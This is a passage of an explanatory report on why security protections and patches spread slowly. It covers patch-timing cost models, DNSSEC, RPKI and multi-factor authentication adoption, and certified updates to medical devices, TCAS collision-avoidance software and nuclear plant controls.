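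In Qualys's data, the share of vulnerability instances still open a week after CISA listed the flaw rose by 8 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but the share still open a week after detection rose by only 2 points. Slower responses to scanner findings therefore don't explain most of the apparent slowdown. Organizations also fixed a smaller share of instances before the listing, 12.1% in 2025 compared with 16.6% in 2024. If CISA listed flaws sooner after disclosure in 2025, that alone would have left less time for early fixes.

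The longest delays are harder to explain away. The share still open after a year rose from 5.1% to 9.0%. The share still open fell by only 0.7 points in the last 12 weeks of that year, so whatever the cause of the delay, more time was doing little to get the remaining machines patched.

### Waiting on purpose

Some delay is deliberate, because a bad patch can also take systems down, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did worldwide in 2024. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, argue that an administrator who doesn't patch promptly may be making a rational choice. The risk from a bad patch falls over time, as other people install it and report problems. The risk of attack rises, as attackers learn about the flaw and share tools for using it. The paper compares two expected costs:

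cost of patching on day t = p_fail(t) × R + E

cost of not patching by day t = p_breach(t) × B

Beattie and colleagues advise patching on the first day on which the expected cost of patching is no higher than the expected cost of not patching. The cost of patching depends on the cost of installing the patch, the chance that it will turn out to be bad, and the cost of recovering if it does. The cost of not patching depends on the chance of a break-in and the cost of recovering from one.

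One study estimated the risk of a bad patch from 136 entries, dated 1999 to 2001, in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities. No patch existed for 24 of them. The makers of the other 112 patches later revised or withdrew 20 (18%), and three of the replacements were faulty too. Half of the problems came to light within 17.5 days, but one took 500. Reports of trouble tailed off after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the study suggests patching at one of those points if an administrator can't estimate the local risk of attack. Shostack, a co-author, adds in *Microsoft and Security* that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that worked. They may therefore wait longer than the real failure rate justifies.

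The paper describes the day when the two risk curves cross as the optimum, but that is not generally the cheapest day. The total expected loss is lowest when one more day of waiting removes exactly as much patch risk as it adds attack risk. As an illustration, take the paper's 18% and 17.5 days, and suppose that a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch and that the chance of a break-in is h per day. Measured in units of R, and leaving out the fixed cost E, the expected loss is about

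L(t) = 0.18 × 2^(−t/17.5) + 10ht.

If h is 0.01%, the loss is lowest when the patch is installed on day 50. Each doubling of h makes the best day 17.5 days earlier, so it falls on day 32 at 0.02% and day 15 at 0.04%. At 0.08%, patching immediately is best, although the two curves don't cross until day 13. The cost ratio and the attack risks are invented, and the 18% failure rate is probably too high, because not every revised patch would have broken this system. A lower failure rate would make the best day earlier.

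Faster exploitation raises h, especially in the first few days. The 2002 argument relied on a fairly quiet period after a patch came out, while attackers were still building their tools. That period no longer exists when attackers are already using the flaw on release day, so waiting even 10 days is hard to justify for a system they can reach from the internet.

Waiting can still make sense for the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use, provided the organization watches for signs that attackers have started using them. It also makes sense where an attack is unlikely to get through and a failure caused by the patch would be very expensive. Beattie and colleagues contrast a private company server behind a firewall with a public web page on a controversial political cause. If a firewall rule already blocks the attack, the company can take the time to test the patch properly.

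An organization can also reduce the risk of a faulty patch without waiting for others to find the bugs. It can install the patch on a few of its own machines first, then on the rest if those still work after a day or two. Waiting for others depends on someone patching early, and Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice to delay would work much less well if everyone followed it.

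Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure, so an organization that patched on day 10 or day 30 would have been in time. The average organization took 242 days, which is too long for deliberate caution to explain. Queues, downtime and machines the organization has lost track of are more plausible causes of a delay that long.

Even a careful calculation of this kind covers only the organization's own losses. A machine infected with a worm like WannaCry can spread it to other organizations, so the best day for the owner to patch is often later than the best day for everyone else.

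## Decades of slow adoption: DNSSEC, RPKI and multi-factor authentication

An organization that patches late still gets the full benefit once it patches. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's system of names, and RPKI, which protects its routing, give early adopters much less because they work only when other organizations have adopted them too. Multi-factor authentication, an extra check at login, protects its adopters immediately, but it also spread slowly, so dependence on others can't be the whole explanation.

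### DNSSEC

When someone types a website's name, their computer asks a server called a resolver to look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The original DNS gave resolvers no way to check that an answer was genuine. An attacker who got a resolver to accept a forged answer could send visitors to a fake site, and because resolvers store answers for reuse, one forgery could misdirect all of a provider's customers. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that planting a forged answer was much easier than most people had thought.

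DNSSEC adds signatures that a resolver can check:

1. The owner of example.com signs its DNS records with a private key and publishes the signatures and the matching public key.
2. The owner sends a fingerprint of the public key to the operator of .com, usually through the registrar that sold the name. The operator signs and publishes the fingerprint.
3. The root of the DNS vouches for .com's key in the same way.
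4. A resolver that already knows the root's key checks every signature from the root down, and returns an error if one is wrong.

The first three steps are signing and the fourth is validation. Domain owners do the work of signing but benefit only if their visitors' resolvers validate, and resolver operators benefit from validating only when someone has signed the names they look up. Signing also creates a risk that unsigned sites don't face, because a site whose signature has expired becomes unreachable for everyone behind a validating resolver.

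The first DNSSEC standard dates from 1997. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) measured both how domains publish DNSSEC records and how resolvers validate them. The study used 21 months of daily records for about 147 million .com, .net and .org domains. By the end, only 0.6% of .com domains and 1.0% of .org domains published a key. About 31% of the domains with keys lacked a record needed for validation, in nearly every case the fingerprint of the key that belongs in the parent zone. A few hosting companies caused most of these failures. Loopia, a Swedish host, had published keys for more than 131,000 domains, but only one had a fingerprint in place, and it was wrong.

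To test resolvers, the team set up web addresses with deliberate signing errors and tried to load them through some 400,000 ordinary users' computers. A validating resolver should have blocked the visit. Of the resolvers observed, 83% asked for signatures. The team could test 4,427 of those repeatedly. Only 12% rejected the bad answers, while 82% requested the signatures and then ignored them, so counting requests would have overstated validation about eightfold.

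DNSSEC validation can be far more common than signing. In Ghana, about 99% of measured users can validate, but the national domain, .gh, is still unsigned, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*. One likely reason is that a few companies run the resolvers that millions of people use. When Google turned on validation for its public resolver in 2013, for example, its users didn't have to do anything.

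Signing also depends on a few companies. CircleID's *How DNS Hosting Defaults Shape DNSSEC Adoption* reports an October 2026 scan of 257 million domains, of which 5.0% passed every check from the root down. The share was 97% at Squarespace and 89% at Spaceship, which signs by default. At Cloudflare and Namecheap, where signing is free but customers have to switch it on, it was 2.3% and 1.6%. It was 0.3% at GoDaddy, which hosts 47 million of these domains, gives each account a few free DNSSEC credits and charges for more.

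Many domain owners start setting up DNSSEC but do not finish. Chung, Levin and colleagues (2017) found that this was true of 40% of those who used an outside DNS company such as Cloudflare. Missing key fingerprints (DS records) are still a problem in some places. CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* describes an October 2026 scan of 158,561 .pk domains in which one passed validation and another 1,230 had signatures but no fingerprint in the parent zone.

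The share of lookups that DNSSEC protects is lower still. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, reports that 0.57% of DNS queries were validated end to end in the third quarter of 2026. That was 55% higher than a year earlier, but 29 years had passed since the first DNSSEC standard.

Some of DNSSEC's supporters blame its slow adoption on its reputation. CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026), by Barbara Jantzen of the DNSSEC nonprofit deSEC, points to a much-shared list of outages and a critical 2015 blog post, and argues that both are outdated. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* instead blames the work of running DNSSEC, especially replacing keys and coordinating with registrars, and the lack of automation at major domains. Reputation may well explain why some hosts don't sign domains by default, but it doesn't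 explain the difference in adoption between Squarespace's customers and GoDaddy's very well, because most of them have probably never heard of DNSSEC. Adoption is also low among companies that know about it. ICANN, which oversees domain names, requires registrars to offer DNSSEC, but CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC* found it enabled on only 9.46% of 698 registrars' own domains.

Weak demand may also be partly rational. If a forged DNS answer sends a visitor to a fake copy of a bank's website, the browser will normally show a warning, because the fake site lacks the bank's certificate. Web encryption therefore already protects ordinary browsing from much of this danger, but it gives less protection to email and to the checks that certificate issuers make through DNS.

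### RPKI

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. For decades, networks accepted these announcements largely without checking them. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route for some of YouTube's addresses. Its international provider passed the announcement on, and YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours, as IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) recounts.

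RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) lets the holder of an address block publish a signed record, called a Route Origin Authorization, naming the networks that may announce it. Other networks download these records and compare incoming announcements with them. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it conflicts with one, and "not found" if no record covers those addresses. A network that enforces RPKI rejects invalid announcements but has to accept "not found" ones, or it would lose contact with everyone who hasn't published a record. The check covers only the network named as the origin, so an attacker can still pass it by naming the right origin and inventing a path to it.

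The address holder publishes the RPKI records, but other networks have to reject the routes that conflict with them. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* notes that the records are useless if nobody rejects invalid routes. A network that rejects them protects its own customers from being misdirected and also protects the rightful address holder, who pays nothing for this.

#### Publishing records

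Address registries began issuing RPKI certificates in 2011, and the standard followed in 2012. A public monitor run by the US standards institute NIST, *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI*, checks each observed pairing of an address block with the network announcing it. For IPv4, the older and more common address type, the share of valid pairs rose from 41.3% in March 2023 to 48.9% a year later and 55.6% in March 2025, according to *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2025), a talk for ARIN, the North American address registry. NIST's figures for April 1, 2026 were 61.7% for IPv4 and 65.5% for the newer IPv6, according to a later talk of the same name (Gorman, 2026).

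These figures fit the logistic curve for new defenses reasonably well. If the ceiling is 100%, the rise from 41.3% to 61.7% in three years implies a speed of

r = [ln(0.617/0.383) − ln(0.413/0.587)] / 3.05 ≈ 0.27 per year.

At that rate, coverage would take about 16 years to rise from 10% to 90%, reaching 90% around mid-2032. In slides from 2025, Gorman reasonably asked whether a plateau was coming, since most of the holders who were easiest to persuade had published by then.

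Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of Chinese routes with records rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, because the national address registry published records for the country's big internet providers. One record grew from 69 entries to almost 20,000. IPinfo's worldwide count of valid routes rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% in September 2026, after gains of three to four percentage points in each of the previous two years. Measured by addresses, China accounted for almost 60% of the gain. The fitted curve gives only about 65% for September 2026, even though IPinfo's count had been running slightly below NIST's. The curve was based on thousands of separate decisions, so it could not have predicted a single decision that covered a whole country.

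North American organizations mostly decide for themselves whether to adopt RPKI, and adoption is more uneven. By early 2026, only about a fifth of the organizations in ARIN's region had registered for it. Gorman notes that about 15% of those had never created a record, so registering had given them no protection.

#### Rejecting invalid routes

Rejecting invalid routes is far less common than publishing route records. APNIC (2026), the registry for Asia and the Pacific, put the rejection rate at 26.6% worldwide, 61.3% in ARIN's region and 13.2% in its own region. Chinese networks could therefore have records for most of their routes while few networks nearby checked routes against any such records.

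Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a network rejects invalid routes itself or gets its routes from a provider that does. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) describes an experiment to separate the two. The team announced its own address block, then published a record that made the announcement invalid, but showed that record to only one of the servers that networks use for checking. Networks that then lost contact with the block were rejecting the route or sat behind a network that was. If several lost contact at exactly the same moment, a shared provider had probably done the filtering, because networks that filter for themselves update on separate schedules.

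Of 21,827 networks measured, 2,942 had protection, and only 1,127 of those did their own filtering. The other 1,815 relied on a provider's filtering. Large networks protect hundreds of smaller ones this way.

Thanks to these large networks, RPKI works better than a rejection rate of 26.6% suggests. IPinfo counted the public observation points from which each route was visible. A typical valid route was visible from 596, a typical route without a record from 595, and a typical invalid route from two. Some invalid routes may be local mistakes that would never have spread far anyway, so RPKI may not account for the whole gap. Kentik says more cautiously that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. Even that limit would have made the YouTube incident much smaller.

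### Multi-factor authentication

A password works for anyone who has it. Attackers guess passwords, trick people into typing them into fake pages, or take them from one company's leaked database and try them at another. Multi-factor authentication requires something else too, so the password alone is not enough to log in. In a common version, the service and an app on the user's phone share a secret when the user enrolls. At each login, the app combines the secret with the current time to produce a six-digit code, and the service does the same calculation and checks that the codes match.

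An attacker can still trick the user into typing the code into a fake page, which passes it to the real site within seconds. Hardware security keys and passkeys prevent this by signing a challenge tied to the address of the site the user is visiting, so the real site rejects a signature made on the fake one.

A service has to offer multi-factor authentication, and the user or the user's employer has to turn it on. The account's owner then gets most of the benefit immediately, even if no one else uses it.

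*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) examined Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. It found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% where the password had already leaked. Over 99.99% of the accounts with multi-factor authentication stayed secure during the study, though most accounts without it probably did too. Microsoft was studying its own product, and customers who turn on extra security may be more careful in other ways, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

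Weaker authentication methods are less effective against targeted attacks. In a Google study reported by OODA Loop, adding a recovery phone number to an account blocked all automated attacks and 99% of bulk phishing, but only 66% of targeted attacks.

#### Before and after providers required it

Companies were selling login tokens in the 1980s, and an open standard for one-time codes came out in 2005. Google offered multi-factor authentication to all its users in 2011. In 2018, one of its engineers said fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. Microsoft said in early 2020 that 11% of its business users had turned it on.

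Providers then began to enroll users in multi-factor authentication automatically or require them to use it. In 2021, Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people, and it later reported that account compromises in that group had halved. That is a much smaller effect than Microsoft's 99%, perhaps because Google already challenged suspicious logins and because the two companies counted different things. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, said in 2022 that about 16.5% of its active users had multi-factor authentication. In 2023, GitHub began requiring it for people who contribute code, and about 95% of those who received the requirement that year complied. The two GitHub groups are not identical, but the gap between their rates is too large for that to matter much.

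A company can require multi-factor authentication and still have systems without it. On February 12, 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access portal that lacked it at Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the US health system. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems, which left pharmacies and hospitals across the country unable to process claims, in some cases for weeks. The breach exposed data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth, which had bought Change in 2022, had a policy requiring multi-factor authentication on such systems. Its chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the company had still been upgrading Change's older technology.

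### The adoption threshold

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) offers an economic explanation for the slow adoption of protections like DNSSEC. An adopter gains little until others adopt, so adoption stalls unless it first passes a threshold. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) applies similar reasoning to routing by simulating internet providers that adopt a protection only when it benefits them.

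A simple version has 100 identical networks. Adopting costs each one c, brings a direct benefit a whatever the others do, and brings a further benefit b for every other network that has adopted. Adopting pays once the number of others exceeds

n* = (c − a)/b.

Suppose there are 100 networks, and adopting costs each one $10,000 (c), brings no benefit on its own (a = 0) and brings $200 for every other network that has adopted (b). The threshold n* is then 50. If 30 networks have adopted, the next one would get only $6,000 in benefits, so it stays out. If 60 have adopted, the next one would get $12,000, so it joins, and the rest follow. Once all 100 have adopted, each gets $19,800 in benefits for its $10,000. They would all be better off, but the first 50 would have to accept a loss at first and trust the rest to follow.

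Lowering the cost to $2,000 brings the threshold down to 10. Adding a direct benefit of $4,000 to the original case brings it to 30. If the direct benefit exceeds the cost, there is no threshold and everyone should adopt immediately.

The model describes the incentives behind DNSSEC and RPKI better than it predicts their adoption. The same resolvers look up domains at Squarespace and GoDaddy, so signing is worth about the same to comparable owners at either host. The threshold is also the same, yet the signing rate is 97% at Squarespace and 0.3% at GoDaddy. The default setting must explain most of that difference. Network effects could still influence the host's choice of default, if GoDaddy sees too little benefit in changing it.

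The number of RPKI records also rose steadily for years, with no sign that it stalled and then took off. Costs and benefits vary in practice, so some holders join early, and each one makes joining slightly more attractive for the next. Networks vary even more in size. Every adopter in the example adds $200, but a provider that filters for hundreds of smaller networks adds far more than any one of its customers could. Persuading 50 well-chosen networks to adopt may therefore do more than persuading 5,000 chosen at random.

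#### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts web traffic so that no one between a visitor and a website can read or change it. Netscape introduced the underlying technology in the mid-1990s, and browsers have supported it ever since. A website that adopted HTTPS could therefore protect nearly all its visitors immediately, without waiting for others to adopt it. In late 2015, some twenty years after the technology became available, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted.

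Website owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In December 2015, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates that software could request and renew automatically, and many hosting companies then turned HTTPS on for all their customers. Google Chrome started marking unencrypted pages with password fields as "not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. By early 2020, about 81% of pages loaded in Firefox were encrypted.

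In the model's terms, free certificates lowered c, and the warnings penalized owners who did nothing. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Google had also begun to favor encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and a few very large sites can shift a figure based on page loads. Still, the fast phase came when doing nothing became worse for owners than adopting. DNSSEC has never had an equivalent warning, and visitors see nothing unusual when a domain is unsigned.

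#### Friction in multi-factor authentication

The direct benefit of multi-factor authentication is immediate, so the model predicts rapid adoption unless the burden on users is high. It is usually free or nearly free, but it takes a little effort at every login, and losing a phone can lock the user out. Suppose someone has a 1% chance per year of losing an account, which would cost them $300, and the extra step removes nearly all of that risk. It saves them about $3 a year on average, but if it adds ten seconds to each of 200 logins a year, it takes 33 minutes of their time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a sensible person could decline a protection that works 99% of the time. Remembering trusted devices, so that users rarely see the extra step, makes people more likely to accept it than any improvement in its security could.

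For a company like Change Healthcare, the same calculation overwhelmingly favors multi-factor authentication, because one account can give access to millions of records. Such organizations face different obstacles, since they must find every login page, replace old programs that don't support a second factor, and help staff who lose their phones. GitHub's requirement mainly stopped programmers from putting the job off. It didn't change how much the protection benefited each of them, and it did little to reduce the effort.

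## Safety certification and updates in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants

A regulator approves an airliner or a nuclear reactor in one particular configuration, and whoever changes it has to show that it is still safe. The owner therefore often can't install a patch at will, as a company can on its own web server.

Much of the cost of showing this doesn't depend on the size of the change. A one-line fix can need nearly the same tests and paperwork as a new feature, so makers and owners save changes up and submit them together. Suppose a submission costs F, r useful changes come along each year, and each change costs w for every year it waits. Submitting every T years then costs an average of

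F/T + rwT/2

per year, which is lowest at T = √(2F/(rw)). With a $1 million submission, four changes a year and a cost of $50,000 for each year that a change waits, the best interval is about 3.2 years. Cutting the price of a submission to a quarter would halve the interval. The figures are invented. As with ordinary patches, owners count only their own losses, so if most of the harm from waiting falls on patients or passengers, w is too low and the interval too long.

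### Medical devices

Most medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A patch that only closes a security hole rarely counts as such a change. According to an FDA fact sheet, makers can always update a device for cybersecurity, and the agency does not typically need to review changes made solely for that purpose.

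The word "solely" matters because a release that also changes how an infusion pump calculates a dose may require the maker to get a new 510(k), and that review would delay the security fix. The rules are stricter for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers.

Many people in the medical device industry have believed that every fix needs FDA approval. MedTech Intelligence's *Myth, fact* lists the belief that makers must go back to the agency for "re-certification", and Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS 2017* (2017) describes an FDA official, Seth Carmody, correcting a similar belief at a conference. Chief Healthcare Executive's *How the FDA Pushes Medical Device Cybersecurity* notes that the agency's guidance from late 2016 had already classed security-only changes as enhancements that makers don't have to report. The belief may have lasted partly because it lets a supplier that doesn't want to pay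 for testing an old product blame the regulator, and few hospital technicians are able to dispute the claim.

The FDA holds device makers responsible for validating every software change, including changes to software they buy from other companies. When Microsoft patches the version of Windows inside a scanner, for example, the scanner's maker has to check that the scanner still works. Hospitals may patch devices themselves, but the FDA recommends that they work closely with the maker, and a hospital that patches a device alone takes on the risk of a malfunction.

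Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, makes patching a condition of approval for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. An applicant must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and must supply patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical flaws. It must also list the device's software components. Most organizations lacked this kind of list when they were looking for Log4j.

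These duties apply to applications made since March 29, 2023. They do not cover a device already on sale until its maker applies for a change that needs review, which gives the maker one more reason not to apply. Hospitals often keep scanners for ten years or more, so equipment that predates the law will probably be common well into the 2030s.

The security company Palo Alto Networks reported in 2020 that 83% of medical imaging devices ran an unsupported operating system. In a 2024 report, Claroty, which sells protection for hospital equipment, put the figure at 14% for all connected medical devices and found at least one known exploited vulnerability (KEV) on 23%. The difference between 83% and 14% doesn't measure improvement over time, because the first report covered only imaging machines, which are often ordinary Windows computers attached to a scanner, and Microsoft had ended support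 for Windows 7 two months earlier. A software company's decision can therefore leave a large class of devices unsupported overnight, without any involvement from the FDA.

### Aircraft software

Makers of airborne software generally follow the DO-178C standard, which assigns each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A (a crash) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, while level D software must meet 26.

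One level A objective requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might give a warning if another aircraft is near and getting closer, or if the pilot presses a test button. These three conditions have eight combinations, and a tester needs at least four of them to show that each condition matters. Adding a fourth condition requires at least one more test. The programmer must also trace the change back to a written requirement, work out what else it might affect and repeat the relevant tests.

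DO-178C deals with engineers' mistakes, while a companion standard, DO-326A, deals with deliberate attacks. DO-326A requires the manufacturer to work out what an attacker could reach and how much harm that could do, add protections and show that they work. A security patch to level A software has to satisfy both standards.

#### TCAS II version 7.1

TCAS II is a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. If a crew does the opposite, TCAS should reverse the instructions. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) says version 7.0 could fail to do so if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as happens when both descend together.

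On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The Russian crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision avoidance system, TCAS, was signaling them to climb. Engineers already knew of problems with the way TCAS reversed its instructions. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, mentions a first estimate from mid-2000 that TCAS would reverse an instruction about once every two months in French airspace. By mid-2002, the estimated rate of late reversals was 4.7 per million flight hours for an aircraft in an encounter where the other aircraft maneuvered against its own TCAS instruction.

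| Date | Event | Years since mid-2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | First estimate of how often reversals occur | 0 |
| July 2002 | Überlingen collision | 2 |
| March 2008 | US and European committees agree on version 7.1 | 7.7 |
| December 2011 | EU publishes the rule requiring version 7.1 | 11.5 |
| March 2012 | Deadline for new aircraft | 11.7 |
| December 2015 | Deadline for existing aircraft | 15.4 |

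The committees' parent bodies approved the new standard in June and September 2008, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. Version 7.1 also corrected a second problem, in which pilots misunderstood an instruction to adjust their vertical speed. Deployment lag in the strict sense therefore lasted up to about seven years, and finding the flaw and agreeing on a fix took about eight. HindSight, EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, called the path to the rule a "rather lengthy process". Even so, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that its deadlines came before those of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

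Before an airline could install the new version, someone had to obtain a certificate approving the installation on that type of aircraft. Aviation Week's *Jet Aviation develops EASA STC for upgraded TCAS* describes a Swiss company obtaining one. Few airlines would have felt much urgency, because each rarely faced the danger. IFALPA mentions up to seven known cases a year, and FlightGlobal reports that researchers found eight in Europe over five years, not counting Überlingen.

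EUROCONTROL's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) compared 15 ways of introducing the upgrade. Some assumed a "late rush", in which most owners do nothing until the last months before the deadline. If owners upgrade their aircraft at a steady rate over four years, the average aircraft waits two years. If they upgrade 20% of aircraft steadily over the first three and a half years and the rest in the last six months, the average wait is 3.35 years, even though everyone meets the deadline.

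### Nuclear control systems

All 104 power reactors running in the US in 2011 had been built with analog controls, which were becoming hard to maintain, according to Nuclear News' *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (2011). The most important of these controls shut the reactor down when a reading such as pressure nears its limit, or start the emergency cooling. Digital versions can check themselves continuously and ignore a failed sensor. They protect against equipment failure but may give attackers more to target.

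A nuclear plant's owner can change equipment without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) prior approval if the change makes accidents and malfunctions no more than minimally more likely, creates no new kind of accident, and passes several other tests. Otherwise the owner needs a license amendment. Software makes these tests hard to pass because one bug can disable every backup at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

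Suppose a reactor has four separate protection channels, any two of which can shut it down, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail together is about 4 × 0.001³, or 4 in a billion. But if 1% of failures come from a bug that all four share, the chance of losing all of them is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is 2,500 times higher. A simple backup of a different design would reduce this risk, which a fifth identical channel would hardly do, but it adds equipment and more to review.

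#### Three applications

| Plant | Application | Approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee | January 2008 | Announced February 1, 2010 | 24 months |
| Diablo Canyon | October 26, 2011 | December 21, 2016 | 62 months |
| Limerick | September 26, 2022 | January 2, 2026 | 39 months |

Oconee, in South Carolina, was the first US plant to get approval for an integrated digital version of both systems. The NRC had cleared the underlying product for use in US plants in May 2000 (NRC 2010). Oconee's owner, Duke Energy, approved the project internally in 2003 and applied in 2006, but withdrew the application because the supplier was still working on the design and the NRC wanted final documents, according to Nuclear Engineering International. After the 2010 approval, Duke installed the $250 million system in one reactor at a time, finishing in December 2013.

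The owner of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, wanted to replace a digital system with a newer one. NRC's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2016) lists 21 supplements the owner sent during the five-year review. Six months before the approval, the owner announced that it would close the plant by 2025.

At the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Constellation is replacing several analog safety systems with a single digital one as part of a $167 million project. It applied under a process the NRC introduced in 2018, which allows approval before the owner has built and tested the whole system. Other owners had been reluctant to try the process first. NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) lists 30 supplements to the application, one of which replaced the entire application because Constellation had left confidential material in the public version.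 The approval lets Constellation finish some earthquake and electromagnetic tests later, but before it restarts the first reactor with the new system. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* reports that installation will take place in phases, with the control rooms done during refueling shutdowns.

#### Reforms since 2025

The NRC (2018) wrote that its guidance on which digital changes plant owners can make without approval was not aimed at replacements of reactor protection systems. In November 2026 the agency proposed deleting such language, which it said had given the "mistaken impression" of a restriction, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). As with medical devices, people had taken the rule to be stricter than the regulator says it was. But plant owners had better grounds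 for caution, because the NRC had warned in the guidance that replacing a protection system would probably raise additional considerations.

The guidance is also based on a report that industry groups wrote in 2001, which the NRC evaluated using a review plan from 1997. In December 2025 the agency proposed adopting a 2018 engineering standard for reactor safety systems. The final rule is planned for October 30, 2026 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026), eight years after the standard.

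The NRC proposed a much broader overhaul on July 1, 2026. According to Power Magazine, it contains 17 measures, including alternatives to long-standing detailed requirements so that plants could focus on the largest risks. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that it would cover existing plants as well as new ones. The changes could shorten reviews, but no plant has yet shown how much time they save on a digital safety system.

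### Why slow change can be safer

In August 2017 the FDA approved a security update for Abbott pacemakers used by about 465,000 patients in the US. Nobody knew of any attack on a patient. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% chance that a pacemaker would stop working completely during the update, or about 14 devices if every patient had it. If a failed update and a successful attack are equally harmful, the update is worthwhile for a patient whose lifetime risk of attack is above about 1 in 33,000. The real threshold is lower because a failure in a clinic with emergency equipment is less dangerous than one at home, but doctors could reasonably advise some patients to wait.

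Changes can also do harm when the review is too shallow. Late in the 737 MAX's development, Boeing gave an automatic system more power to push the nose down, but some of the safety documents the regulator relied on still described the weaker version. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Even an update outside the safety system can disturb it. In March 2008 an engineer updated software on an office computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and the reactor shut down safely, but the two-day outage was expensive.

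At Duke Energy's Oconee nuclear plant, slow installation gave people time to catch mistakes. The NRC approved the design but left 40 items for inspectors to follow up. According to Nuclear News, the designers had not fully considered how staff would test the system while it was operating, and the NRC's reviewers missed this because they did not yet have the test procedures. Duke still had two reactors to convert and could use what it had learned from the first.

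Old equipment may also be safer from attack than its age suggests. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a computer display of safety readings for almost five hours. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. The reactor was already shut down, and an analog backup of the display kept working because it had no software to infect. But the worm had entered through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall, so isolation protects a system only if someone keeps checking for such connections.

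### Ways to shorten the wait

A regulator can approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The FDA has had explicit power to do this since December 2022. The maker describes the changes it expects and how it will test them, and changes within the plan need no new application. This works well for predictable changes, such as retraining a program that reads X-rays, but adds little for security-only patches, which seldom needed an application anyway. Advance approval also has limits. The NRC had cleared the basic product used at the Oconee nuclear plant almost ten years before it approved the plant's own version, because much of the risk lay in how the parts fitted together.

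Separating security functions from safety functions reduces the retesting that a security patch requires. If a pump's network software runs on one chip and its dose calculation on another, with a narrow, fixed connection between them, the maker can patch the network software without retesting all the dose software. DO-178C allows a similar separation between programs of different levels on one computer. The maker still has to show that the barrier works. FDA (2026) also warns that attackers who compromise any part of a connected system, including the servers that deliver updates, can affect a device's safety. Designers have to build in this separation from the start, so it does little for scanners and reactors already in use.

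Hospitals can protect old devices immediately by isolating them on the network and allowing only the connections they need. This requires no approval and no help from the manufacturer, so it is probably the best option for a scanner that will never get another patch. But a hospital can't completely cut off a scanner that has to send images to doctors. ICAO took a similar interim step for TCAS in 2003, five years before the software fix was ready, by making it clearer that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. This reduced the danger, but the software fix was still needed for encounters in which someone did not follow TCAS.

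### How much of the delay comes from the rules

The FDA's rules probably account for little of the delay in applying security patches to medical devices, and misunderstanding of those rules may add more. The maker also has to decide that an old product is worth testing, and the hospital has to find the device and take it out of use for the update.

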